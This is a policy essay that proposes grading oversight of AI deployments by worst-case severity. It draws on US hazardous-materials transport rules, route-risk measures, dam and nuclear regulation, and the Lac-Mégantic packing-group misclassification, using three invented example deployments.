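# Grading oversight of AI deployments by the severity of worst-case consequences

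## Dangerous cargo rules and the AI deployments they might guide

Hazardous materials are substances that a government has designated as dangerous to health, safety or property in transport, such as gasoline, explosives, chlorine and radioactive sources. In the United States, shippers and carriers must meet more requirements as the cargo becomes more dangerous. A drum of paint needs a correct description and a sound container. A tank of poison gas also needs warning signs on the truck, a security plan, and a carrier with a good enough safety record to hold a federal permit. Regulators set these requirements in advance, based on the type and quantity of cargo, and carriers must meet them on every trip, even though nearly all trips end without incident.

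Governments could treat artificial intelligence in a similar way, grading each use of an AI system by the worst harm it could cause and overseeing the higher grades more strictly. Whether that would work depends partly on how the hazmat rules function and partly on how closely an AI system resembles dangerous cargo or the person driving it.

### Who does what

Two agencies in the US Department of Transportation matter most for dangerous cargo on the road. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) writes the Hazardous Materials Regulations, which cover trucks, trains, aircraft and ships. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees trucking companies, rates their safety and can order unfit ones off the road. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2025), a notice about automated transport, lists the Federal Aviation Administration, the Federal Railroad Administration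 and the Coast Guard as PHMSA's partners for the other modes of transport.

The shipper, the company that offers a material for transport, must decide which of nine hazard classes the material belongs to and, for many materials, which packing group, a grade of danger from I (great) to III (minor). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Shipper's responsibility* (2019), the shipper must also confirm that the rules allow the chosen container. Packaging, labels, documents and warning signs all depend on the classification, according to PHMSA's *How to Use the Hazardous Materials Regulations*, so a classification error affects all of them. FMCSA's *How to Comply with Federal Hazardous Materials Regulations* describes identifying the material as frequently the most difficult part of the shipper's job.

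The carrier moves the cargo. It must check that the shipper has described and packed the material properly, provide a mechanically sound vehicle, and secure the load. If a package leaks because nobody braced it well enough, the carrier is at fault. The driver works for the carrier or owns the truck, and must repeat hazmat training at least every three years. These roles overlap in practice, so the law assigns duties by task. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements* bind each person who performs a regulated function, so a trucking company that fills in the shipper's paperwork is responsible for it.

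State officers do much of the roadside checking. For example, *Hazardous Materials Enforcement*, a page from Florida's highway safety department (FLHSMV), lists shipping papers among the items that inspectors commonly examine. Federal agents also visit shippers, almost always unannounced. FMCSA gives the maximum civil penalty as $79,976 per violation, or $186,610 if the violation caused death, serious illness, severe injury or substantial property damage.

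When something goes wrong, fire crews and police arrive knowing nothing about the load, and the shipping paper is their main way to identify it. PHMSA notes that emergency services train their staff to find and read these papers at the scene. Much of the hazmat system exists to help these responders, who have no contract with the shipper or carrier and no say in whether the truck sets out.

Much of the system is international. A United Nations committee of experts publishes model rules for dangerous goods, which become binding only when a government or treaty adopts them. The United States revised its regulations to match international standards, largely to help trade, and adopted the UN method of approving packages, under which a container of any design qualifies if it passes drop, leak, pressure and stacking tests. US regulators add a vibration test. In Europe, the same UN model underlies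 ADR, a 1957 treaty on carrying dangerous goods by road between countries, which European Union members also apply to domestic trips. A drum of acetone therefore bears the same UN identification number in Ohio and in Austria. The federal safety permit, however, exists only in US law.

### A tank of chlorine, from classification to delivery

Water plants disinfect with chlorine, some of which travels by tank truck as a liquefied gas. Regulation of such cargo starts with classifying it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) places a gas in Division 2.3, "gas poisonous by inhalation", if it is known to be toxic enough to humans to endanger health during transport. Where human data are inadequate, a gas counts as poisonous if its LC50, the concentration in air that kills half of the animals exposed in tests, is no higher than 5,000 parts per million.

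Gases have four hazard zones instead of packing groups. FindLaw's *Class 2—Assignment of hazard zone* reproduces the boundaries. Zone A covers gases with an LC50 of up to 200 parts per million, zone B those up to 1,000, zone C those up to 3,000, and zone D the rest. Chlorine falls in zone B.

The shipper enters the chemical's name, class and identification number on the shipping paper, adds a warning that the gas is poisonous to inhale, and states the hazard zone. The paper must also give an emergency telephone number. Someone who knows the material, or can immediately reach a person who does, must answer it at any hour while the load is in transit. The shipper and carrier must both register with PHMSA and keep a security plan, which is required for any quantity of the gas. The carrier also needs a safety permit, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Fitness Procedures* require for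 zone B gases in bulk containers. Placards, the standard warning signs, go on each side and each end of the truck.

Some of the equipment is specific to chlorine. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Class 2 (gases) materials* requires a chlorine truck to carry an approved gas mask and a kit for controlling leaks from the fittings on top of the tank. It also prohibits moving the truck while a loading or unloading line connects it to the plant.

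The driver keeps proof of the permit in the cab, along with the telephone number of a colleague who knows the route and can confirm that the truck is roughly where it should be. The driver contacts the company at the start and end of each duty period and at pickup and delivery, and the driver or the company keeps a record of these contacts for six months. States may also designate roads that placarded trucks must use or avoid, following procedures in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* for hazmat routing.

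At the destination, the person unloading the chlorine must stay within arm's reach of a means of stopping the flow, except briefly while working the controls or watching the receiving tank. If gas escapes and kills someone, puts someone in hospital or forces the public to evacuate for an hour or more, the carrier must telephone the federal government as soon as practical and follow up with a written report.

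A truck carrying a single drum of flammable paint would need a shipping paper and a trained driver, but no placards, permit, security plan or check-in calls. The difference is due to the toxicity of the gas and the size of the tank, so nobody has to estimate the chance that a given truck will crash on a given day.

### Why look to other industries

AI regulation is new, and many basic choices remain open. Researchers therefore study how governments have handled other hazardous or complex technologies, hoping to find designs to copy and mistakes to avoid. They have mostly picked their examples by intuition. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) tried to find examples systematically by searching across US federal agencies.

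They scored agencies on five measures: the number of binding restrictions in their regulations, the share of staff with doctorates, the fines they had imposed on very large companies, the frequency of terms for assessing risk, and the frequency of terms for analyzing uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency scored far higher than the others. Several financial regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the office that licenses commercial rocket launches also scored in the top 5 percent overall.

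PHMSA did well on only one measure. Its regulations contained 687,605 restrictions, counted by words such as "shall" and "must", which placed it tenth among all the agencies. It did not reach the overall shortlist. These results are weak evidence about whether its methods would suit AI, since a count of restrictive words mainly shows how much an agency regulates. Anderson-Samways and colleagues state that their results are suggestions for further study, not endorsements.

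A sixth measure, of which agencies focus on tail risks (harms of low probability and high consequence), would have been more relevant to grading by severity. The researchers discarded its results because the experts who checked their list of search terms agreed on fewer than half of the terms, about what chance would produce. Of the five regulatory experts they interviewed, two thought that no US agency explicitly tries to deal with tail risks, while others named agencies that do.

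The case for studying hazmat law rests on its structure, not on any ranking. Hazmat law sorts activities by how bad the consequences could be, does so before any accident, and assigns specific duties to specific people in each category. An AI regulator might want all three features, but the analogy can only suggest a design, so each borrowed rule needs its own evidence that it works for AI. Chlorine's toxicity does not change, whereas developers replace AI models within months and their customers keep connecting them to new tools.

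### Cargo and driver

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as software, accounts or machines. For example, an agent might draft a letter, find the address, send the letter and deal with the reply, whereas a chatbot that only drafts the letter for someone to copy out is not an agent. The developer is the company that builds the underlying AI model, and the operator is the organization that puts it to use. A deployment is one AI system in use by one operator, with a given set of tools, permissions and surroundings. One model can therefore be used in thousands of deployments that have little else in common.

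The developer is in something like the shipper's position, since it knows the most about what the model can do. The operator resembles the carrier, but only loosely, because a carrier delivers the chlorine unaltered, while an operator may retrain a model, give it new tools or remove limits that the developer set. Hazmat law assigns duties according to the task performed. Under that rule, an operator that changes what a model can do has taken on part of the shipper's work, and could also take on the shipper's duty to classify.

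The more important question is what the AI system itself resembles, and there are two answers. A model with a dangerous capability, meaning one that could enable mass harm, for example in biology or cyberattack, is like the cargo. The danger is in the model itself and goes wherever the model goes, so the natural precautions are to control who has access to it, have the developer protect it from theft, and inform the people who receive it about what it can do.

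Other AI systems are dangerous because of what they control. A critical asset is a system whose failure would cause severe harm, such as a power grid, a water plant or a payment network. An agent in charge of one is like the driver of a tank truck. The same driver might carry furniture on Monday and chlorine on Tuesday, and a mistake on Tuesday could do far more harm even though the driver's abilities are the same. Precautions for drivers cover competence, supervision, permitted routes and a way to stop the vehicle.

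A rough way to tell the two cases apart is to imagine disconnecting the agent from all its tools and accounts. If most of the danger would disappear, the agent is dangerous as a driver. If most of it would remain, because a malicious person could still get harmful help by asking questions, the model is dangerous as cargo. A rule written for one kind of danger can miss the other. For example, testing a model's knowledge of biology doesn't show whether it can be trusted with a pumping station, where even a modest model with no dangerous capability could do great damage.

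Trucking law can treat a dangerous substance, such as chlorine, separately from the driver because the substance does not control the truck. An AI agent that has both a dangerous capability and powerful tools combines the two kinds of danger, and either may make the other worse.

### Three invented deployments

The following three examples test each part of the hazmat model. Each is invented and represents a type of deployment, not a real product or organization.

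The first is an office assistant, an agent that an accounting firm gives access to an employee's email account. It reads incoming messages, drafts and sends replies, and arranges meetings. It can disclose confidential documents or mislead a client, and its messages carry whatever authority the employee's address does. It controls no machinery and handles no dangerous materials.

The second works at a water utility that supplies a medium-sized city. It reads sensors at the treatment plant and adjusts the amounts of chemicals added to the water. Human staff are on duty and can take over. The model behind the agent has no special scientific knowledge, so the agent is almost purely a driver.

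The third is a biology research agent at a university laboratory. It reads papers, proposes experiments and can order synthetic DNA from a commercial supplier. The agent resembles the cargo because its model has advanced biological knowledge, and it also resembles the driver because its purchasing account lets it act on that knowledge in the physical world.

The accounting firm's assistant and the laboratory's system might well run on the same model from the same developer. If a rule graded deployments only by model, both would then get the same grade, and a system for answering email would be treated as strictly as one that orders DNA. Grading them only by tools and permissions would separate them, but it would leave out the information the office assistant could give anyone who gained access to it.

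## Grading by the worst case instead of by expected harm

A regulator could grade the office assistant, the water utility's agent and the laboratory's agent by the worst harm each could cause without knowing how likely any of them is to fail. Safety engineers in most industries would find that odd, because they usually judge an activity by both how bad an accident would be and how often to expect one. Hazmat planners have debated the same choice quantitatively for decades when choosing truck routes.

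### Hazard, severity, probability and risk

A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, such as the toxicity of chlorine. Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened. It depends on the surroundings as well as the hazard, so the same tank of chlorine could poison thousands of people in a city and nobody in a desert. Probability is how likely the outcome is over a stated period or activity, such as a year or a trip. *Hazardous Materials Transportation* (Erkut, Tjandra and Verter, 2007), a review of research on planning such shipments, defines risk as a measure of the probability and severity of harm to exposed people, property or the environment.

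The distinction matters because average losses give little idea of how bad a single accident can be. In one year's US figures, reproduced by Erkut and colleagues, the average truck accident or incident involving hazardous cargo cost $414,000, not much more than the $340,000 for one without. Those hazardous-cargo cases that ended in an explosion averaged $2.1 million. All US hazmat incidents in 2003 killed 15 people, yet a single derailment at Mississauga, Ontario, in 1979 released chlorine and forced 200,000 people to leave their homes.

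### Two roads for one truck

When the law allows a choice of roads, a planner can describe each stretch by p, the probability of an accident that releases the cargo, and C, the number of people a release there would affect. The most common way to combine them is expected harm, the sum of p × C over all the stretches. This is the average number of people affected per trip over many repeats of the same trip. The US Department of Transportation used this measure in its 1994 guidelines.

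Other measures give more weight to disasters. A planner can add up C alone, which gives the number of people exposed and ignores how likely a release is. Risk-averse harm is the sum of p × C^α, where α is above 1. If α were 1, one accident that harms 100 people would count the same as 100 accidents that harm one person each. With α at 1.5, the single large accident counts ten times as much as the 100 small ones combined. The planner can also look only at the largest C anywhere on the route, which is the worst case.

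Suppose a truck can go through a city or around it on a rural road. In the city, the probability of a release is 1 in 1,000,000 per trip, and a release would affect 10,000 people. The rural road is narrow and winding, so the probability is 1 in 50,000, but a release would affect only 1,000 people.

| Measure | City route | Rural route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm (sum of p × C) | 0.01 | 0.02 | City |
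| People exposed (sum of C) | 10,000 | 1,000 | Rural |
| Risk-averse harm (sum of p × C^1.5) | 1.00 | 0.63 | Rural |
| Worst case (maximum C) | 10,000 | 1,000 | Rural |

The risk-averse planner changes routes when α reaches about 1.3. A release is 20 times as likely on the rural road, but the city has 10 times as many people in danger, so the routes tie when 10^α = 20. No calculation can show which α is correct, because α expresses how much more a society minds one large disaster than many small accidents with the same total harm.

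The people-exposed and worst-case measures agree in this example only because each route has one value of C. If the rural road passed fifteen villages of 1,000 people each, it would expose 15,000 people, more than the city route, but the worst single release would still affect only 1,000.

Erkut and Verter (1998), in *Modeling of Transport Risk for Hazardous Materials*, compared risk measures on the US road network and found that different measures usually led to different "optimal" routes. The best route by one measure could be very poor by another.

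Erkut and Ingolfsson (2000), in *Catastrophe Avoidance Models for Hazardous Materials Route Planning*, argued that expected harm leaves out the caution many decision-makers feel about rare disasters. They offered three ways to include it. The first is to minimize the largest number of people exposed at any point. The second adds a penalty for variance, which is roughly p × C². In the example above, the penalty is 100 for the city and 20 for the rural road, so a planner who gave it a weight of more than 1/8,000 would avoid the city. The third uses an exponential formula for how much people dislike large losses, but its values quickly become unmanageable. Erkut and colleagues give a case with 10,000 people exposed in which the value for one stretch of road exceeds 10^36. Erkut and Ingolfsson concluded that minimizing the maximum was the easiest method to compute and perhaps the most intuitive.

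Conditional risk, the average harm per release, has a serious flaw as a compromise measure because it can fall when releases become more frequent. For the city route, it is 10,000 people. Suppose the route also had a dangerous bend in an uninhabited area, where a release is as likely as in the city but would affect nobody. Releases would be twice as frequent, yet the average harm would fall to 5,000. Erkut and colleagues consider the measure unsuitable for planning for this reason. A regulator who graded AI operators by the average severity of their past incidents would make the same mistake, since an operator could improve its grade by having more trivial failures.

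Analysts who want to see the whole range of outcomes draw an FN curve, which plots how often to expect an accident that affects at least N people, for every value of N. Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have used such curves to make decisions about hazardous installations. The curve shows both frequent small accidents and rare large ones, but drawing it requires a probability for each level of harm, and AI regulators don't have those probabilities.

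### The argument for severity tiers

A consequence tier is a category assigned by worst-case severity, regardless of probability, with requirements fixed in advance. Discarding information is normally a bad idea, so anyone proposing such tiers for AI needs to explain why probability should get less attention than usual.

The argument for grading by the worst case is that regulators have no reliable probabilities of harm for new AI systems. Some of the possible harms are irreversible, so regulators cannot safely wait to learn the probabilities from accidents. The companies responsible could not pay for a catastrophe, so the prospect of paying will not make them careful enough. On this argument, requirements should depend on how bad the worst outcome would be.

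The claim that probabilities are missing is largely true of rare AI failures. In other industries, engineers can estimate the probability of a rare failure from the known failure rates of parts. US aviation authorities can therefore require that failures that would prevent a safe landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite this limit and would like regulators to explore similar ones for AI, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions.

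Testing alone would be slow. If a system runs for n hours without a catastrophic failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing that the water utility's agent causes a disaster less than once in a million hours would therefore take three million disaster-free hours in realistic conditions. A thousand copies running continuously would need about four months, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

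Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) treats AI as a possible case. He doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of AI producing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

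But Sunstein also thinks that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often put a probability within a range, such as 1 to 5 percent, and then work out whether a precaution would break even. Suppose that a mistake by the water utility's agent could do $1 billion of harm, and that having an engineer approve unusual doses would cost $50,000 a year. The precaution is worth its cost if it lowers the annual probability of the disaster by at least 1 in 20,000. The regulator does not need an exact probability, but does need some reason to think that the probability was above 1 in 20,000 without the precaution. The case for ignoring probability is even weaker for everyday failures, since an accounting firm can count how often its assistant sends a message to the wrong person.

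Irreversibility matters because regulators usually learn from accidents. Sunstein notes that waiting can turn uncertainty into measurable risk as data arrive, but that delay can also cause many deaths. If the laboratory's agent helped someone release a new pathogen, regulators would learn from the accident only after it had killed people.

But harm can be irreversible without being catastrophic. Nobody can unsend a confidential email, and a death in a road accident is permanent. Caution can also do permanent harm, since patients may die if a rule delays a medical use of AI. Irreversibility justifies stricter oversight mainly when the harm is also large, so a measure of severity should include both the number of people affected and how long recovery would take.

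The most direct reason to look at severity is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. The threat of lawsuits normally encourages companies to take precautions, but a company with $10 million in assets loses $10 million whether it causes $20 million of damage or $2 billion. Losses from hazardous cargo can reach that range. Erkut and colleagues report an estimate that evacuations cost $1,000 per person, so one the size of Mississauga's would cost $200 million even if nobody died. They also report that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $2.8 million, so a release that killed 1,000 people would represent a loss of $2.8 billion.

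This reason would hold even if everyone knew the probabilities, because the amount of damage a company can't pay for depends on the size of the disaster. But it supports compulsory insurance as much as it supports tiers. It also applies unevenly, since the largest AI developers could pay for far more damage than a small operator could, while a tier based only on severity would treat a rich company and a nearly insolvent one the same way.

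### Sunstein's objection to worst-case thinking

The most extreme form of concern with the worst case is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One gamble ends in either $100 or a gunshot, and another ends in either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person who has no idea of the odds and follows the rule takes the second gamble.

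The rule seems reasonable there partly because the person gives up only $50. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made most sense when the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Sunstein objects that real regulation seldom meets the condition about gains. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate large benefits to health, safety and income.

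He adds that a society that spent heavily to remove 20 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability might have nothing left for another hazard that was 90 percent likely to do extremely serious harm. People may not notice the imbalance. Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and pay little attention to large differences in its probability. Legislators who wrote severity tiers after a frightening incident could make that bias permanent.

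Sunstein does not reject worst-case rules. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defended precautions against catastrophe, partly because people sometimes underestimate the expected value of enormous losses, and partly because politicians may put off precautions that have immediate costs but bring benefits only in the distant future. In his 2024 essay, the case for a worst-case rule depends on how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and on how much a society loses by guarding against it.

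Severity tiers can pass this test more easily than a ban. US law still allows trucks to carry chlorine, although the worst case remains possible, but it requires a permit, a gas mask and some telephone calls. Sunstein's objection becomes stronger as the top tier's requirements become more expensive, and a defense of a tier that prohibited deployment would have to address the benefits lost as well as the harm avoided.

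### If every agent could cause a catastrophe

Another objection is that severity tiers would fail to separate deployments, because people can imagine a catastrophic worst case for almost any general-purpose agent. All three invented deployments could end up in the top tier. The office assistant, for example, could reveal a password that lets criminals into a client's network, and the client could be a hospital. Koessler and colleagues include AI's general-purpose nature among the arguments against using risk thresholds, and the difficulty remains when grading ignores probability.

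Gardiner's answer is to consider only realistic outcomes. Sunstein rightly points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic is a judgment about its probability, so no workable severity system can avoid probability entirely. But a regulator can make that judgment once, when writing the rule, and give every operator the same scenario to analyze.

### How regulators fix the worst case

The US chemical accident rule explicitly grades by the worst case. It requires owners of plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous substances to calculate how far a worst-case release would reach. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines that release as the failure of the single vessel or pipe whose harmful effects would reach farthest. For a toxic gas, the owner must generally assume that the whole quantity escapes in ten minutes. A water plant that keeps chlorine in separate one-ton containers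 would therefore model the loss of one container, at 200 pounds a minute.

According to EPA, a smaller vessel may produce a worse case than the largest one if it is hotter, under higher pressure or closer to the edge of the site. EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* explains that owners may also take account of written limits on how much a vessel holds. For example, if a plant's procedures limit a tank to half full, the worst-case release is half the tank's capacity.

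Passive containment counts too, because it works without having to be switched on. For example, EPA allows the owner of a refrigerated gas to model a pool of liquid instead of a cloud of gas if a barrier would hold the spill more than a centimeter deep. The owner can't count sprinklers or automatic shutoff valves, because they have to operate at the right moment.

An accident could be worse than the prescribed scenario if, for example, a fire burst several containers at once. According to Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, EPA requested comments on whether counting only the largest vessel underestimates the danger where many small ones are stored together on pallets or racks. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2011) also require owners to study an alternative scenario that is more likely than the worst case.

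An AI regulator could prescribe scenarios in the same way. The water utility might have to assume that its agent sends the most harmful command its permissions allow, at the worst possible hour, and that nobody intervenes for a fixed time. A pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose would count as limiting the harm, as a barrier around a tank does. Software that watches for unusual commands would not count, because it might fail when needed. The accounting firm might have to assume that its assistant sends the entire mailbox to a stranger. That would be serious for the firm's clients but not a catastrophe, so the assistant could remain in a low tier.

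Dangerous knowledge is harder to handle this way. A scenario for the laboratory's agent would have to specify who is asking for help, how skilled they are and how long they have. Depending on those assumptions, the result could range from a failed experiment to a pandemic. The same problem would arise for the office assistant if it ran on the same model.

Dam regulators use a simpler scale. *Hazard Potential*, from Hawaii's Department of Land and Natural Resources (DLNR), gives three ratings. A low rating means that officials expect no deaths and only minor losses, mostly on the owner's land, if the dam fails. A significant rating means no expected deaths but wider economic or environmental damage, and a high rating means that at least one death is probable. The ratings don't account for the dam's condition or how likely it is to fail, so a crumbling dam above an empty valley may be rated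 lower than a sound new one above a town. Officials use the ratings to set priorities and identify additional requirements.

About 17 percent of the more than 91,000 dams in the US inventory had a high rating in 2018, so grading by severity can still single out a minority. But the top category is crude because it includes both a dam above one farmhouse and a dam above a city. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials reproduces a complaint that state and federal systems differ significantly and rely on undefined phrases such as "may cause loss of life". The word "may" makes the rating depend on probability again, without specifying how likely the loss of life must be.

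Dam ratings also count incremental harm, the damage a failure would add to what the flood would have done anyway. An AI rule could copy this by having evaluators compare what a person can do using an AI agent to what the same person can do using a search engine and a library.

In addition to severity, the Bureau of Reclamation, which manages federal dams, uses annualized failure probability and annualized life loss (expected deaths per year). An owner can use severity to decide which dams need close attention, and probability to decide which of them to repair first.

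### Why nuclear regulators turned to probability

Nuclear regulation began with a prescribed worst case and later added probabilities. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission assessed proposed reactor sites by checking that the plant's safeguards would protect the public in a "maximum credible accident", typically the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. It set aside more severe accidents as not credible. As reactors became larger, engineers grew less sure that the containment building would hold if the core melted, so the commission's judgment about which accidents were credible mattered much more.

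The *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, used fault trees and event trees to estimate the probabilities of reactor accidents. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If an accident requires two valves to fail, and each fails independently once in 1,000 uses, the accident's probability is 1 in 1,000,000. An event tree starts with one failure and works forward to its possible consequences.

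The analysts found that small leaks and other ordinary faults contributed more to the danger than the dramatic pipe rupture regulators had focused on. In 1979, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Severity tiers for AI could go wrong in the same way if companies prepared for the specified catastrophe and neglected ordinary failures that were more likely to hurt people.

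AI regulators cannot simply copy the nuclear solution, though. Nuclear analysts had failure records for valves, pumps and motors, but AI agents have no comparable parts with known failure rates. Two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake at the same time, so an analyst cannot multiply 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 1,000 to get the chance that both fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also still requires US plants to show that they can withstand a set of prescribed accidents, and it uses probabilities in addition.

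### AI tiers based on expected harm

Some researchers would grade AI by the probability of harm as well as its severity from the start. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes tiers based on expected harm. Each tier would have safety measures fixed in advance, as in hazmat law. For example, a 1 percent chance of serious harm and an 85 percent chance of fairly insignificant harm might both be acceptable, while a 5 percent chance of the serious harm and a 95 percent chance of the insignificant one might both be unacceptable.

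Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a good place to begin. Organizations already report many attacks, and minor attacks that use AI will probably come before major ones, so analysts would have data. Where numerical estimates are impossible, they would grade systems using representative harmful scenarios, and where scenarios also fail, by capabilities. They would add safety margins to keep borderline systems out of too low a tier, with wider margins where the potential harm is greater. A poorly understood system could therefore be graded mainly on its capabilities, much as it would be under severity tiers.

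Both approaches are hard to apply to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its designers or users. Caputo and colleagues say its severity is difficult to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. A regulator who ignores probability still has to choose one of those outcomes as the worst case.

The two approaches differ most in what an operator can do to reach a lower tier. Suppose the water utility installs monitoring software that halves the chance of a harmful dose going unnoticed. Under one version of the Oxford proposal, evaluators would measure how much each precaution reduces risk, and the software might move the agent down a tier. Under severity tiers, the agent would stay in the same tier because the worst possible dose would be the same. A pump with a lower maximum flow could move the agent down a tier under either system.

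Expected-harm tiers therefore reward a wider range of precautions and let companies look for cheap ones. But the tiers rely on estimates, often from companies that would save money if the estimates were low. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates. Caputo and colleagues suggest reporting or outside audits as a check, and accept that fixed requirements might work better while the science is immature or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost and risk.

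Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies define how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, and then make most decisions by testing for those capabilities. A regulator could design severity tiers similarly, using rough probabilities to set the boundaries between tiers and the requirements for each. The water utility would then only have to establish how much harm its agent could do, not how likely that harm is.

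## Sorting by inherent danger: hazard classes and AI capabilities

Hazmat law grades a substance by its own properties before the route or the driver is taken into account. The nearest AI counterpart is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards. How well the two match depends largely on testing, and measuring what an AI model can do is much harder than measuring the temperature at which a liquid becomes easy to ignite.

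### How a substance gets its grade

The nine hazard classes group goods by kind of danger: explosives (class 1), gases (2), flammable liquids (3), flammable solids and related substances (4), oxidizers and organic peroxides (5), poisons and infectious substances (6), radioactive material (7), corrosives (8) and miscellaneous goods such as lithium batteries (9). The numbers don't rank severity, so a class 8 acid may be more or less dangerous than a class 3 solvent. Some classes have divisions, such as those for gases that are flammable (2.1), neither flammable nor poisonous (2.2), or poisonous by inhalation (2.3).

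Packing groups rank substances, and they rank flammable liquids by flash point and initial boiling point. The flash point is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapor to form an ignitable mixture with air inside a test vessel, and the initial boiling point is the temperature at which it starts to boil. J. J. Keller's *§173.121 Class 3—Assignment of packing group* (2024) reproduces the US criteria, and J. J. Keller's *Packing Groups* (2024) gives Canada's, which have the same boundaries between groups.

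| Packing group | Flash point | Initial boiling point |
|---|---|---|
| I (great danger) | Any | 35 °C or below |
| II (medium danger) | Below 23 °C | Above 35 °C |
| III (minor danger) | 23 °C to 60 °C | Above 35 °C |

Acetone boils at 56 °C and has a flash point of about −20 °C, so it belongs in group II. Diesel fuel, with a flash point usually above 50 °C, belongs in group III. Shippers can often look up a common substance's group in a federal table, and need these criteria only when the table lists more than one group.

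eCFR's *§ 173.120 Class 3—Definitions*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, lists the approved methods for measuring flash point and requires shippers to test a mixture in the form they will ship. If the mixture's flash point is above −7 °C, the tester lets up to a tenth of a sample evaporate and tests what remains. The lower of the two results counts, because a nonflammable ingredient might evaporate first and leave a more flammable liquid behind.

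The packing group of a poison that people might swallow depends on its LD50, the dose that kills half of the animals in a test. J. J. Keller's *§173.133 Assignment of packing group and hazard zones for Division 6.1 materials* (2026) gives upper LD50 limits of 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for group I, 50 for group II and 300 for group III.

For inhaled poisons the measure is the LC50, the equivalent concentration in air, which also determines the hazard zones of gases such as chlorine. Poisonous liquids can fall only into zones A and B, and their zone depends on how easily the poison can reach people as well as how toxic it is. According to the table in FindLaw, a zone A liquid must have an LC50 of no more than 200 parts per million and evaporate readily enough for its vapor to reach 500 times the LC50. A liquid with an LC50 of 100 parts per million belongs in zone A if its vapor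 can reach 50,000 parts per million at room temperature. If the vapor can reach only 2,000, which is 20 times the LC50, the liquid belongs in zone B, where the minimum is ten times.

Many substances are dangerous in more than one way. The eCFR gives the example of a flammable liquid in group II that is also a group I poison if swallowed. The shipper classes it as a flammable liquid but must use group I, because the strictest group takes precedence.

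The shipper classifies the material, although it would often save money by choosing a milder grade. This conflict of interest is tolerable because the tests are repeatable and the property they measure normally stays the same during the journey. An inspector who doubts the paperwork can repeat the test on a sample and should get nearly the same result. If experience shows that a material is more or less dangerous than its flash point suggests, a federal official can reclassify it.

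### The wrong packing group at Lac-Mégantic

On the night of July 5–6, 2013, a train loaded with crude oil stood unattended on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014) describes how a fire broke out in the locomotive after the engineer had left, firefighters turned the engine off, and the air pressure that held the locomotive's brakes then leaked away. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, the train rolled about seven miles, reached 65 miles per hour, and derailed near the center of Lac-Mégantic. About 6 million liters of oil escaped. The fire and explosions killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings.

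The shipping papers listed the oil as packing group III. Two months after the accident, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2013) announced that the papers had understated the hazard. Its investigators had tested samples from tank cars that survived intact and found that the oil met the criteria for group II. They could still check the shipper's classification because those cars held the same oil the shipper had loaded in North Dakota.

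Canadian Manufacturing's *Lac-Megantic* reported that investigators thought the misclassified oil's low flash point partly explained why it ignited so quickly. The air temperature that night was 22 °C, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail Safety Advisory Letter 12/13*. A true group III liquid has a flash point of at least 23 °C, so at that temperature it would not quite have given off enough vapor to ignite. But a derailment at 65 miles per hour produces plenty of heat, so a group III oil might well have burned too.

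A correct label would not have made the oil less flammable or ensured that the brakes were set properly, and it would have changed few of the precautions. The rules then in force allowed railways to carry group II crude in the same type of tank car, Class 111. Emergency crews look up advice by UN identification number, which is the same for crude oil in all three groups. US law did require a security plan for bulk flammable liquids in groups I and II but not in group III, so a correct label might have made the shipper and carrier think more carefully about where the train would stand unattended.

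The board's final report listed 18 contributing factors. The misclassification was not one of them, and appears instead under "Other Findings" in the copy of the conclusions in Elizabeth May MP's *Backgrounder*. The same document warns of a continuing risk wherever flammable liquids travel in Class 111 cars without enhanced protection. A grade can reduce harm only through the requirements attached to it, and in 2013 moving from group III to group II added few that would have helped the town.

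The board also asked regulators to review how suppliers and shippers determine the properties of dangerous goods. Crude oil varies from well to well, so a shipper who relies on an old test or a typical value can be wrong about a particular load. This problem is more serious for AI developers, because each new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

### The thresholds developers use

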